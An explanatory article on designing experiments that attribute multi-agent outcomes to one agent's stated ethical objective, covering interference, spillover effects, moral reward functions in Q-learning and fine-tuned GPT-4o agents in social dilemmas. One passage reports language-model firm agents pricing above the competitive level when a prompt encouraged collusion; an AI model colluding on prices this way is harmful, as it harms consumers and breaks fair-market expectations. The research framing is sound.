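# Experiments that attribute multi-agent behaviour to agents' stated ethical objectives

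## The question and the basic experiment

An artificial agent is a computer program that repeatedly takes in a situation and chooses an action. Some agents learn to act through reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to repeat choices that led to a higher numerical reward. Others run on large language models, which read a description of the situation and write the next move. A developer can give either kind an ethical objective, as a reward function for a reinforcement learning agent and usually as text for a language model. When several agents share a game or simulation, giving one of them an objective may also change what the others do.

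Researchers run these experiments to find out whether a group of agents would have behaved differently if one agent had been given another ethical objective and everything else had stayed the same. Observing a single group can't answer this, because a group that shares evenly and includes an agent told to be fair might have shared evenly without that instruction. The researcher needs to see the same group under another objective, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "the same group" when its members react to one another.

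The objectives mostly come from three traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarianism judges acts by their consequences and favours the one that brings the greatest total benefit to everyone affected. Deontological ethics judges acts by duties or norms, such as keeping promises, which bind even when breaking them would do more good. Virtue ethics focuses on good character, including traits like fairness and kindness. Experimenters must reduce each theory to something a program can act on. For example, they might reward a utilitarian agent for the players' combined payoff.

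The setting is usually a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. The best move under self-interest differs from the best move under most ethical objectives, so changing an agent's objective can visibly change its behaviour.

The basic experiment changes the objective of one agent, called the focal agent. The other agents are its partners. In one experimental condition, or arm, the focal agent might have a utilitarian objective; in another, it might have a selfish one or none. The partners, the rules, the payoffs and the information each player receives stay the same. Each complete play of the game is a run. The experimenter does many runs in each arm and compares the arms' averages.

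Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi ran a large two-player version in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They gave each learning agent one of six reward functions, one selfish and five moral, and paired every type with every type in three social dilemmas, for 100 runs of 10,000 rounds per pairing. Comparing the six types in one game with the same type of partner is the basic experiment.

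One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 2 each, while a lone defector earns 4 and the cooperator it faces earns 1. By the end of training, a selfish partner defected against every type of agent. A selfish focal agent also defected, so the pair earned a total of 4 points per round. A utilitarian focal agent cooperated. Its objective therefore raised the pair's total to 5, but the focal agent earned 1 point instead of 2, while its partner earned 4 instead of 2.

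### Potential outcomes when agents interact

In statistics, a potential outcome is the result a unit would show under a given treatment, whether or not it gets that treatment. If the treatment is a drug, each patient *i* has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the drug and Yᵢ(0) without it. The drug's effect on that patient is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), but nobody ever observes both outcomes.

As Bhadra and Schweinberger explain in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), the subtraction isolates the effect of the patient's own treatment only if other patients' treatments do not affect that patient's outcome. This condition is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) divides the assumption into two parts, that units do not interfere with each other and that the treatment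 has no hidden variations. Interference is the more basic problem for groups, but hidden variation is also a concern when objectives are written in words, because two prompts that both count as "utilitarian" may have different effects.

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) gives the example of farmland plots that don't interfere with each other because they are far enough apart. Hudgens and Halloran use infectious disease as an example of interference in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008), since whether one person falls ill depends on who else has had the vaccine. A social dilemma violates the no-interference assumption by construction, because every player's payoff depends on every player's move, and in a repeated game each move can also depend on earlier ones. Yᵢ(1) then has no definite value, as Ogburn and VanderWeele point out in *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014).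 For example, an agent's payoff under a utilitarian objective may be quite different with selfish partners than with kind ones.

The repair is to write each outcome as a function of every agent's assigned objective. Let **z** = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) list the objectives of four agents, with *u* for a utilitarian objective and 0 for no stated objective. Agent *i*'s potential outcome becomes Yᵢ(**z**). With two possible objectives per agent there are 2⁴ = 16 different lists, and so 16 potential outcomes for each agent. If agent 1 is the focal agent and Y without a subscript is the group's total, the effect of its objective on the group is

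Y(*u*, 0, 0, 0) − Y(0, 0, 0, 0).

This is one of many possible comparisons. Y(*u*, *u*, *u*, *u*) − Y(0, 0, 0, 0) compares a group where everyone has the objective with a group where nobody has it, and it can give quite a different result. So can changing agent 1's objective when its partners are already utilitarian. Bhadra and Schweinberger warn that under interference there are no universal definitions of causal effects. A researcher who reports "the effect of a utilitarian objective" should therefore state the two lists being compared.

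One run shows the outcomes for only one list. This is a serious obstacle with a single human population, and *Challenges in Statistics* describes causal inference under interference as typically impossible without further structure. That structure is easier to supply with artificial agents, because the experimenter can restart the group with another list. If the runs share no memory, nothing that happens in one can affect another, and interference stays inside the group. The independent unit is then the run rather than the agent, so 50 runs of four agents give 50 independent observations of a group, not 200. Since agents usually act partly at random, Y(**z**) also varies from run to run, and the effect to estimate is a difference between averages.

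### Own, spillover and group effects

Four agents hold 10 units each. Each agent chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the four. An agent that contributes *c* when the total contribution is *C* ends the round with 10 − *c* + 2*C*/4 units. An agent gets back only half a unit for each unit it contributes, so a selfish agent keeps everything. The group ends with 40 + *C* units, which is highest when every agent contributes everything.

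Suppose nobody contributes when no agent has a stated objective, so the group's payoff is 40. The experimenter then gives agent 1 a utilitarian objective, and it contributes 10 instead of 0. If its three partners don't react, the group's payoff rises by 10, to 50. If they have seen agent 1's generosity in earlier rounds and each gives 2 more, the payoff rises by a further 6, to 56.

The own effect is how much the focal agent's objective changes its own conduct, here 10 units. The spillover effect is how much the same objective changes the partners' conduct, here 2 units each and 6 in total. The group effect is the change in the whole group's outcome from both, here 16 units.

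A researcher who looks only at the run with the utilitarian agent, and subtracts the partners' average contribution from the focal agent's, gets 10 − 2 = 8, which is none of these quantities. The partners make a poor comparison group because the focal agent's objective has already changed their contributions. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* recounts Sobel's 2006 result that, under interference, a simple difference in means mixes direct and spillover effects even when the experimenter assigns treatments at random.

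The split also depends on whether one counts contributions or payoffs. The focal agent accounts for 10 of the 16 in contributions, and the partners for 6. The focal agent's payoff falls from 10 to 8, while each partner's rises from 10 to 16, so the changes are −2 for the focal agent and +18 for the partners combined. Both splits sum to 16, but the first measures changes in conduct and the second measures gains and losses. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) defines an indirect effect as the average effect of units' treatments on other units. This indirect effect is close to a spillover effect if the outcome is conduct, but it is a different quantity if the outcome is money.

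This distinction matters when reading published measures. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a suite of multi-agent test games, proposes the average payoff of the background agents as a sign of side effects on them. In the contribution game, that average rises by 6, but 5 of those 6 points would occur even if no partner changed its behaviour, because each partner receives a quarter of the focal agent's doubled gift. In Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, an extreme case, the selfish partner's payoff rose from 2 to 4 although its conduct did not change, so the spillover effect was zero and the whole group effect came from the focal agent.

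When partners do change, the focal agent's objective can affect them in more than one way. If they read the agent's instructions or hear what the instructions contain, Ogburn and VanderWeele would class this as direct interference, in which one unit's treatment itself affects another unit. If they see only the agent's contributions and respond to those, the mechanism is contagion, in which one unit's outcome affects another's. Both mechanisms produce a spillover effect, but only direct interference requires the partners to know anything about the objective.

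The 10 and 6 units add up to 16 partly because every unit in the pot is worth the same in this game. Suppose the group earns a bonus only when the pot reaches 14 units. Neither the focal agent's 10 units nor the partners' 6 would earn the bonus alone, but together they do, so it makes little sense to ask which of them it came from. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They change one action in a recorded sequence and separate the effect that travels through everyone's later actions from the effect that travels through the environment. The two effects need not add up to the total if both are measured from the same starting point, but they do if the environment's effect is measured with the agents' responses already in place.

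The same researchers apply this to a simulated case of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in which a clinician and an AI assistant choose the treatments and the treatment fails. They estimate that overriding one of the assistant's recommendations would have given an 82 percent chance of success. They attribute 45.6 percent of that effect to what the clinician and the assistant would have done afterwards, and the rest to the patient's changed state. They change a single action rather than an objective, but the effect of changing an objective can be divided in the same way. Much of a large group effect may come from other agents' responses.

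### What it means to hold the partners fixed

"All else equal" requires the partners to stay fixed across arms, which can mean keeping the same specification, the same policy or the same realised actions.

Partners have the same specification if they keep the same prompt and model weights (the numbers set by training), or the same reward function. This is the loosest and most common sense in which partners are held fixed. The partners in Tennant and colleagues' study were fixed only in this sense. They kept their reward functions but learned from scratch against each new focal agent, so a partner could finish with a different strategy in each arm. An experiment of this kind measures the full group effect, and a spillover effect that includes whatever the partners learned.

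A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. When policies are held fixed, an agent's partners stop learning but still react to what it does. For example, a partner whose policy is to match last round's average contribution will still give more beside a generous agent. An experiment with fixed policies can therefore measure only the own effect and the part of the spillover effect that comes from reacting. The original Melting Pot suite takes a similar approach. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) separates the physical environment, the background population and the focal agents, and its protocol allows no learning during the test. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines a related quantity, the effect of an agent's action that travels through a chosen set of other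 agents when those agents respond as they naturally would.

For language-model agents these two meanings nearly coincide. If nobody retrains the model between rounds, the same weights, prompt and settings give the same policy, provided that the conversation so far counts as part of what the agent observes. But *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing human users, argues that an identical prompt does not guarantee an identical simulated person. For example, a model told that it is a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach may fill in the traits of a serious athlete if the coach uses technical terms, but those of someone less active if the coach uses general terms. The coach's way of talking is the treatment, and it has changed who the user is, which no treatment could do in a trial with real people.

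Whether this spoils an experiment on a group of agents depends on the partners' role in the study. If they stand in for people, a partner that becomes a more trusting character alongside a utilitarian agent biases the estimate. If the researcher wants to know how these particular language models behave together, the same shift is one way a spillover effect arises.

Under the strictest meaning, the partners make the same moves in the same order in both arms, for instance because the experimenter replays a recorded run. The spillover effect is then zero by design, leaving only the own effect and its immediate consequence for the group. This is close to what Ogburn and VanderWeele call a controlled direct effect, in which the variable that would carry the influence is set to the same value in both arms. Replaying a run makes the experiment less realistic, since a recorded partner may answer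 an offer that nobody made this time. Triantafyllou and colleagues raise a related objection, that freezing one agent's later actions also removes the ways other agents' behaviour depends on that agent.

In the contribution game, the choice can make a large difference. Suppose each partner contributes 2 extra units, 1 in reaction to what it sees and 1 because it trained beside a generous agent.

| What stays the same in the partners | What can still change | Change in group payoff | What it contains |
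|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Policies and actions | 16 | Own effect, reactions, learning |
| Policy | Actions | 13 | Own effect, reactions |
| Realised actions | Nothing | 10 | Own effect only |

All three numbers are correct answers to the question of what happens to the group "with the partners held fixed". A researcher who runs the game all three ways can recover the separate effects by subtraction, at least where the payoffs add up as neatly as they do here. In a repeated game, the own effect can also vary between the rows, because the focal agent reacts to its partners' responses.

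### Stated and operative objectives

An experimenter controls only the stated objective, the goal or value given to the agent in words or as a reward function. The operative objective is the goal that best explains what the agent does. Tennant and colleagues found a difference between the two. They rewarded one agent for equal payoffs, but it produced less equality than the other moral agents in all three games, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it exploited those agents in 15 to 20 percent of runs. The researchers traced this to incomplete learning after 10,000 rounds, and with longer training the agent slowly began to cooperate. Because its reward function alone was a poor predictor of its behaviour, the case shows why such experiments need a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change.

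Different rewards also produced nearly the same behaviour. Agents with utilitarian, deontological and kindness rewards all learned to cooperate in every game, and an agent with a half-and-half mix of equality and kindness rewards was practically indistinguishable from the pure kindness agent. An agent's conduct in these games would therefore not reveal which of the four rewards it had. Comparing the utilitarian focal agent with the selfish one supports the claim that assigning the utilitarian reward changed what the pair earned. It gives no reason to credit utilitarianism in particular, because a kindness reward had the same effect.

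## Agents whose objective is a reward function

The utilitarian and kindness agents in Tennant and colleagues' study behaved alike because their rewards favour the same move in every round of all three games. Researchers can calculate this from the reward formulas before training an agent, and can use the same method to find partners and payoffs for which the two objectives would produce different behaviour.

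### How the agents learn

The agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the total future reward from making move *a* in situation *s*. The situation here is simply the pair of moves from the previous round. That gives four situations and two possible moves, so each agent has eight entries, all of which start at zero. After every round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

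Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)].

*R* is the reward from that round, and max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the best entry in the new situation *s*′. The learning rate α is 0.01, so each correction closes 1 percent of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one round later counts for 90 percent as much. An agent normally makes the move with the higher entry, but it makes some moves at random to find out what rewards they bring. The random share falls steadily from 100 percent to zero over the 10,000 rounds.

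The types of agent differ only in the formula for *R*. The table gives each formula and its value in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The selfish agent's row contains the game's own payoffs.

| Reward | Formula for one round | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
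| Equality | 1 − (difference in payoffs ÷ sum of payoffs) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness rescaled to 0–1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated last round, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |

### What each reward predicts

A selfish agent gets 1 more point of reward by defecting, and a utilitarian agent gets 1 more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. The kindness agent gets 5 more points by cooperating, and its reward formula doesn't include the partner's move.

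The equality agent does best by matching its partner's move. Its reward does not favour cooperation in itself, because two defectors score as highly as two cooperators.

The mixed agent's behaviour depends on β, the weight its reward gives to equality. Against an opponent that always defects, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.6β for cooperating and β for defecting, so it should cooperate as long as β is below 0.625. Tennant and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments, which explains why this agent behaved like the pure kindness agent. In further tests, it became more defensive only when β was very high.

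The deontological agent's penalty applies only after its partner has cooperated, so a partner that always defects never triggers it. Both moves then earn 0, and the reward favours neither. Yet in the experiment this agent cooperated with its selfish partner in every run.

The update rule suggests why the deontological agent keeps cooperating under constant exploitation. Cooperating always earns it 0, so the entries for cooperating stay at zero. After a partner's defection, defecting also earns 0 and the best entry in the next situation is 0, so the entry for defecting stays at zero too, and the two tie. If the code follows the published rule, the agent's move then depends on how the program breaks ties, and it must break them in favour of cooperation to produce exploitation in 100 percent of runs. The agent's reward therefore doesn't account for its continued cooperation.

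Tennant and colleagues also tested the six agents against four opponents with fixed strategies, taken from game theory tournaments. One always cooperates, one always defects, one moves at random, and one, called Tit for Tat, copies the other player's last move. The formulas predict that a fully trained agent will make the following moves.

| Reward | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Random | Tit for Tat |
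|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate, narrowly |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Equality | Cooperate | Defect | No preference | Repeat own last move |
| Kindness | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Mixed | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Deontological | Cooperate | No preference | Cooperate after cooperation, otherwise no preference | Cooperate after cooperation, otherwise no preference |

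Playing against Always Cooperate distinguishes the selfish agent from all five moral agents, and playing against Always Defect distinguishes the equality agent from the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents. Tit for Tat is a poor test of moral objectives because a patient selfish agent should also cooperate with it. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30 points to the selfish agent, compared with 29.2 for defecting once and then returning to cooperation.

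The utilitarian agent and the kindness agent can't be told apart by their play against any of the four opponents. Switching to the other two games doesn't help, because cooperating raises the total payoff in both, whatever the partner does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns 2. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while its partner earns 1.

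Distinguishing a utilitarian agent from a kindness agent requires a game in which cooperating with a defector lowers the total payoff. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns 0. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but against a constant defector the total is 5 if the agent cooperates and 6 if it defects. A utilitarian agent should therefore defect where a kindness agent would cooperate.

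A different change, adding a tenth of each agent's own payoff to its reward, would separate the deontological agent from the kindness agent. It would break the deontological agent's tie, so in the original game that agent would defect against a constant defector, while the kindness agent would still cooperate.

### What the pairings showed

The equality agent's results in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly fit its reward function. It defected alongside the selfish agent in every run, as expected of an agent rewarded for equal payoffs. Paired with a copy of itself, it ended in mutual defection in half the runs. Mutual defection already gives both agents the highest possible equality reward, so this needn't mean that learning had failed. Incomplete learning better explains why the agent occasionally exploited steady cooperators, since cooperating too would have earned it a higher reward.

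In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two selfish agents ended in mutual cooperation in 21 percent of runs. The figure rose above 40 percent when the focal agent was utilitarian, deontological, kind or mixed, but the other percentages suggest that these moral agents did not make their selfish partners more cooperative.

Two selfish agents both cooperated in 21 percent of runs and both defected in at most 25 percent, so in at least 54 percent one cooperated and the other defected. The two agents are identical, so each should be the cooperator in about half of those runs, or 27 percent. A selfish agent paired with another selfish agent therefore cooperated in roughly 48 percent of runs or more. Paired with one of these moral agents, it defected in 56 to 57 percent of runs and so cooperated in about 43 percent. With 100 runs per pairing, a gap of that size could be chance. Mutual cooperation doubled because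 the moral agent always cooperated, and there is no sign that this made the selfish agent cooperate more.

These figures also suggest that the selfish agents hadn't finished learning. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent paired with a partner that always cooperates gets 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, so a fully trained selfish agent should defect in every run. In the Stag Hunt, an agent with the same kind of partner gets 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, yet selfish agents exploited their partners in up to 43 percent of runs.

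The likely cause is the timing of exploration. Early in training both agents move mostly at random, and against a random partner both moves give an average reward of 3 in both games. The rewards differ only as the partner starts to favour one move, and by then the selfish agent has almost stopped trying the alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting against a random partner gives an average reward of 3 and cooperating gives 2, so the selfish agent can learn to defect from the start.

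Tennant and colleagues explain the differences between games mainly by the players' greed, which tempts them to exploit a cooperator, and their fear of being exploited. That reading is plausible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the other two games incomplete learning may account for much of what the selfish agents did. The researchers found that varying the learning rate made no difference, but they tested this only on pairs of selfish agents and then chose the smallest value. Training every pairing for longer would show how much of the pattern remains.

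### Could the size or pattern of the rewards explain the differences?

The kindness reward is 5, while the equality reward is at most 1. This difference in size alone could explain why kindness agents learned to cooperate more reliably.

In this design, the size of the reward alone can't change the agent's behaviour. Every entry in the agent's table starts at zero, so multiplying the reward by ten multiplies every later entry by ten. The agent only compares entries with one another, so it makes exactly the same moves. If the reward is the sum of two parts, however, enlarging only one changes the balance between them and can change behaviour. Size alone can also matter for neural networks, because their training methods often limit how far a single update can go.

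The pattern of the reward matters more. Under the kindness reward, cooperating earns more than defecting by the same amount in every round. Under the equality reward, cooperating earns 0.6 more than defecting if the partner cooperates and 0.6 less if the partner defects, so the average difference is zero while the partner moves at random. This would make the equality agent slow to learn even if equality were easy to achieve, and the selfish agent has the same problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The deontological reward is sparse (usually zero) and disappears once the partner stops cooperating.

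An experimenter can test for this with a control reward that has the same pattern but no moral content. A control for the equality reward could give 1 when the moves differ and 0.4 when they match. If agents with that reward also learn slowly, the reward's pattern explains the slow learning. A control for kindness could give 5 for defecting. Agents should learn that just as fast as they learn kindness, so speed of learning would no longer distinguish the two arms.

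### Freezing the partners

The partners also make a difference between arms harder to attribute, because they learned alongside the focal agent. The difference can come from the focal agent's conduct, from what the partner learned in response, or from chance events early in training that changed what both agents learned.

The usual remedy is to train a set of selfish partners, freeze their policies, and put exact copies of them into every arm. The Melting Pot evaluations of 2021 also trained their background populations first and then froze them. For Q-learning agents, freezing means copying eight numbers. Freezing also makes learning easier for the focal agent, because the best response to its partner doesn't change between rounds.

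A frozen partner's behaviour depends on the agents it trained with. A selfish agent that has met only other defectors has little recent experience of cooperative partners, so what it learned about responding to them may be badly out of date. A kind focal agent would repeatedly put it in those situations. Training the partners with a mixture of agent types before freezing them reduces the problem, but the results still depend on the mixture.

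Freezing the partners' policies also removes an effect that the researcher may want to study. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) uses moral rewards in mixed populations and reports that some types of moral agent steer selfish ones towards cooperation. A selfish agent with a frozen policy could respond to a moral agent's moves, but it couldn't learn to be more cooperative. Researchers therefore need to run the experiment both with partners that learn and with partners that don't.

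### Outcome measures that restate the objective

Tennant and colleagues measure three outcomes over the 10,000 rounds: the players' combined payoff, the equality of their payoffs, and the payoff of whichever player earned less in each round. By their definitions, the first two are the utilitarian reward and the equality reward, each added up over the rounds.

A utilitarian agent that raises the combined payoff has done what its reward trained it to do. This result is useful as a manipulation check, which an agent can fail, as the equality agent did. But it can't show that a utilitarian objective is better for a group than an equality objective, because choosing the combined payoff as the measure decides the question in the utilitarian agent's favour.

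The choice makes a large difference when a utilitarian agent replaces a selfish one paired with a selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agents played their final moves in every round, the measures would change as follows.

| Outcome over 10,000 rounds | Selfish focal agent | Utilitarian focal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Combined payoff | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Equality score | 10,000 | 4,000 |
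| Payoff of the lower earner | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The utilitarian objective improves one outcome and worsens the other two. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two equality agents ended in mutual defection in 40 percent of runs, which is the worst joint result in that game but earns a perfect equality score. The lower earner's payoff is the most independent of the three measures because no agent was rewarded for it. Reporting all three, and saying which ones match an agent's objective, lets readers see where an agent did well only on the measure it was rewarded for.

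### Training language models on an objective

Developers can also build an objective into a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its weights. Researchers have done this through reinforcement learning, using deontological and utilitarian rewards in a repeated social dilemma. The models played against opponents with fixed strategies and opponents that learn, and they learned strategies that fitted their rewards. The researchers then examined how far those strategies carried over to games with other payoffs.

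Such a transfer test is less informative if cooperating is also the utilitarian move in the new game, because a model that has only learned to cooperate will pass. The modified Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier would be more informative, because a model that had learned to maximise the players' total payoff would stop cooperating with a constant defector.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, define a utility function that gives a number to each possible strategy, and use it to calculate the best strategy for many different payoffs. They then fine-tune the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate worked solutions. In this supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from correct answers instead of from rewards for its own moves.

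Their "rational" agent has a utility function equal to its own expected payoff. Their "moral" agent uses a formula from economics called *homo moralis*, inspired by Kant's idea that one should act on rules one could want everyone to follow:

utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff, given beliefs about the partner + κ × own expected payoff if the partner used the same strategy.

The researchers set κ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. Each agent trained on 400 examples of a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. For 80 percent of the examples, the researchers kept only payoffs for which the target objective led to a different strategy from rival objectives such as altruism.

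The agents played 50 sessions with each of six sets of payoffs. The table gives their average percentage of cooperative choices, alongside results from 112 people in an earlier study with the same payoffs.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o without fine-tuning | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperate after the other player cooperated | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
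| Cooperate after the other player defected | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The measured effect of the moral objective depends on the baseline. The agent with this objective returned cooperation 89 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the rational agent and 98 percent for the original GPT-4o. Other models would give different baselines. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models, almost never cooperated in this game without fine-tuning.

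The moral agent's lower average comes largely from one set of payoffs, and this is the best evidence that it learned more than a habit of cooperating. In that set, mutual cooperation pays 45 each, while a lone defector earns 90 and its partner 10. If everyone answered cooperation with defection, a player equally likely to move first or second would average 50, more than mutual cooperation pays. The moral formula therefore gives no special reason to return cooperation here, and the agent did so only 32 percent of the time. In the other five sets, mutual cooperation pays more than the equivalent average, and the agent always returned cooperation. The original GPT-4o returned it at least 90 percent of the time in all six sets.

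The rational agent is less convincing because it always cooperated when moving first, even where its own stated beliefs made this a bad choice. With the same payoffs (45 each for mutual cooperation, 15 each for mutual defection, and otherwise 90 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator), it estimated about a 50 percent chance that the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation, and a 47 percent chance that the other player would answer defection with cooperation. On those beliefs, cooperating is worth about 27 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent cooperated because its training data included many cases in which cooperating first was the best move.

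Both agents did worse in games they hadn't trained on. In the Trust Game, one player can invest money with another, who either returns a share or keeps everything. A selfish recipient would always keep everything, but the rational agent returned a share 55 percent of the time. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the least equal version, the rational agent always rejected the offer, even though accepting would have left it with 15 points instead of 10. The researchers say a Kantian player would propose the unequal split and accept any offer, but the moral agent always proposed the equal split and accepted only 49 percent of unequal ones.

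Lu and colleagues also estimated which utility function would best explain each agent's choices. Their estimate of κ was 0.05 for the original GPT-4o, 0.41 for the moral agent and 0.17 for the rational agent, whose training examples assumed a κ of zero. They also estimated guilt, or how strongly an agent avoids earning more than the other player. Both sets of training examples assumed no guilt, but the moral agent's estimate was 0.44, down from 0.61 in the original model. Some of its cooperation may therefore be left over from GPT-4o's default behaviour. The researchers treat these estimates as summaries of behaviour, not as measurements of what goes on inside the model.

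The two fine-tuned agents may also have trained on different situations as well as different answers, because the filter can select different payoffs for each objective. Training both on identical payoffs would remove that difference. Adding a third agent, fine-tuned on the same payoffs with answers unrelated to either objective, would show what the extra training does by itself. That training evidently has some effect, because fine-tuning on these games also made GPT-4o more resistant to attempts to bypass its safety rules and improved its scores on a test of social bias.

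Merely describing the rational or moral preference in the prompt didn't work well in the same games. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o cooperated at high rates with either description and responded little to changes in the payoffs. Their prompts were short and contained no formula, so the comparison doesn't show how well a more carefully written prompt would work.

These games had no live partner. The agent stated what it would do in each role and what it expected from an unnamed participant, and it kept no memory between scenarios. The results therefore measure an own effect and can't include a spillover effect. Lu and colleagues come closer to a group experiment with a simulated market in which two firms repeatedly set prices. They compare the prices with the Nash level, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion,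 every type of agent priced above that level. The original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the rational agent charged less, and the moral agent charged the least. When the prompt stressed competition, the rational agent priced at the Nash level and the moral agent well below it.

A firm's price in such a market depends on its own objective and its rival's earlier prices. If both firms switch from the rational to the moral model together, the lower price could come from each firm's preference for low prices, its response to a cheaper rival, or both.

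## One agent told to follow an ethical objective

In the simulated market, changing one firm's objective and leaving its rival's alone would show how that objective affects the price. To make such a change, the experimenter only has to add a few sentences to one agent's prompt. Since the same model can play every agent, runs with and without those sentences differ in nothing else.

Adding a passage that states an ethical objective also lengthens the prompt, and the passage may use words with strong associations or tell the agent which move to make. An experimenter who only compares runs with and without the passage attributes all of these effects to the objective. Separating them requires more experimental conditions.

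### The arms of the experiment

In the four-agent contribution game, the focal agent's prompt could differ between arms as follows.

| Arm | Text added to the focal agent's prompt | What the arm shows |
|---|---|---|
| No objective | None | What the group does anyway |
| Neutral text | "The game runs on a computer, and every round takes about the same time." | The effect of having extra text at all |
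| Ethical objective | "You are a utilitarian, and you want the greatest total benefit for all players." | The combined effect of the objective and its wording |
| Self-interested objective | "You are an egoist, and you want the greatest possible benefit for yourself alone." | Whether any stated goal would have the same effect |
| Plain rule | "Choose whatever will make the total payoff of all players as large as possible." | Whether the moral vocabulary matters |
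| Paraphrases | Several rewordings of each text above | Whether the result depends on one choice of words |

Each text has 14 words, and all of them should go in the same place in the prompt.

Suppose the group's average payoff is 60 with no stated objective, 63 with the neutral text, 72 with the utilitarian text, 71 with the plain rule and 52 with the selfish text. The utilitarian text raises the payoff by 12, of which 3 comes from adding any text of that length and 9 from its content. The plain rule produces 8 of those 9, so the word "utilitarian" contributes very little. A researcher who ran only the utilitarian and selfish arms would report a difference of 20 but wouldn't know how much came from the utilitarian text raising the payoff and how much from the selfish text lowering it.

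If the text in the selfish arm also raised the payoff, the likely explanation would be that any stated goal makes the agent attend more closely to the game.

The ethical text describes a character ("You are a utilitarian"), while the plain rule gives a command ("choose whatever will"), so a careful experimenter would also test the plain rule worded as a description, such as "You want the total payoff to be as large as possible." If the agents can talk, the plain rule also helps to explain the partners' behaviour. A focal agent that calls itself a utilitarian may influence its partners through the label alone. The partners would then contribute more in the utilitarian arm than in the plain-rule arm, even though the focal agent contributed the same in both.

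Testing paraphrases shows how much results vary between prompts that all count as "utilitarian". If one wording raises the payoff by 9 and another lowers it by 2, the experimenter can't yet attribute either effect to utilitarianism. More runs with the same wording won't help. It is better to write about ten versions, divide the runs among them, and report how much the result varies between versions. The neutral and selfish prompts need paraphrases too, because one odd sentence in a comparison arm can distort the result just as badly.

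Some models already cooperate so often that an ethical objective can have little visible effect. In Lu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time it moved first, so an ethical prompt could barely make it more cooperative, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the prompt doesn't work. Running the no-objective arm first shows whether cooperation has room to increase.

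### Why the baseline must be a group

Comparing a model's answers when asked alone with its behaviour in a group that includes a utilitarian agent is not enough to show the effect of that agent's objective, because discussion alone can shift a model's moral judgements. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found this shift in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, and then in pairs or threes of its own copies, which had no ethical objective and discussed each case for up to six rounds.

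The groups gave more utilitarian ratings than the lone models. The shift came from "personal" dilemmas, where someone must harm a person directly, such as by pushing them to their death to save five others. In these, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch. All six models shifted, Gemma 3 the most, but GPT-4.1 shifted reliably only in groups of three.

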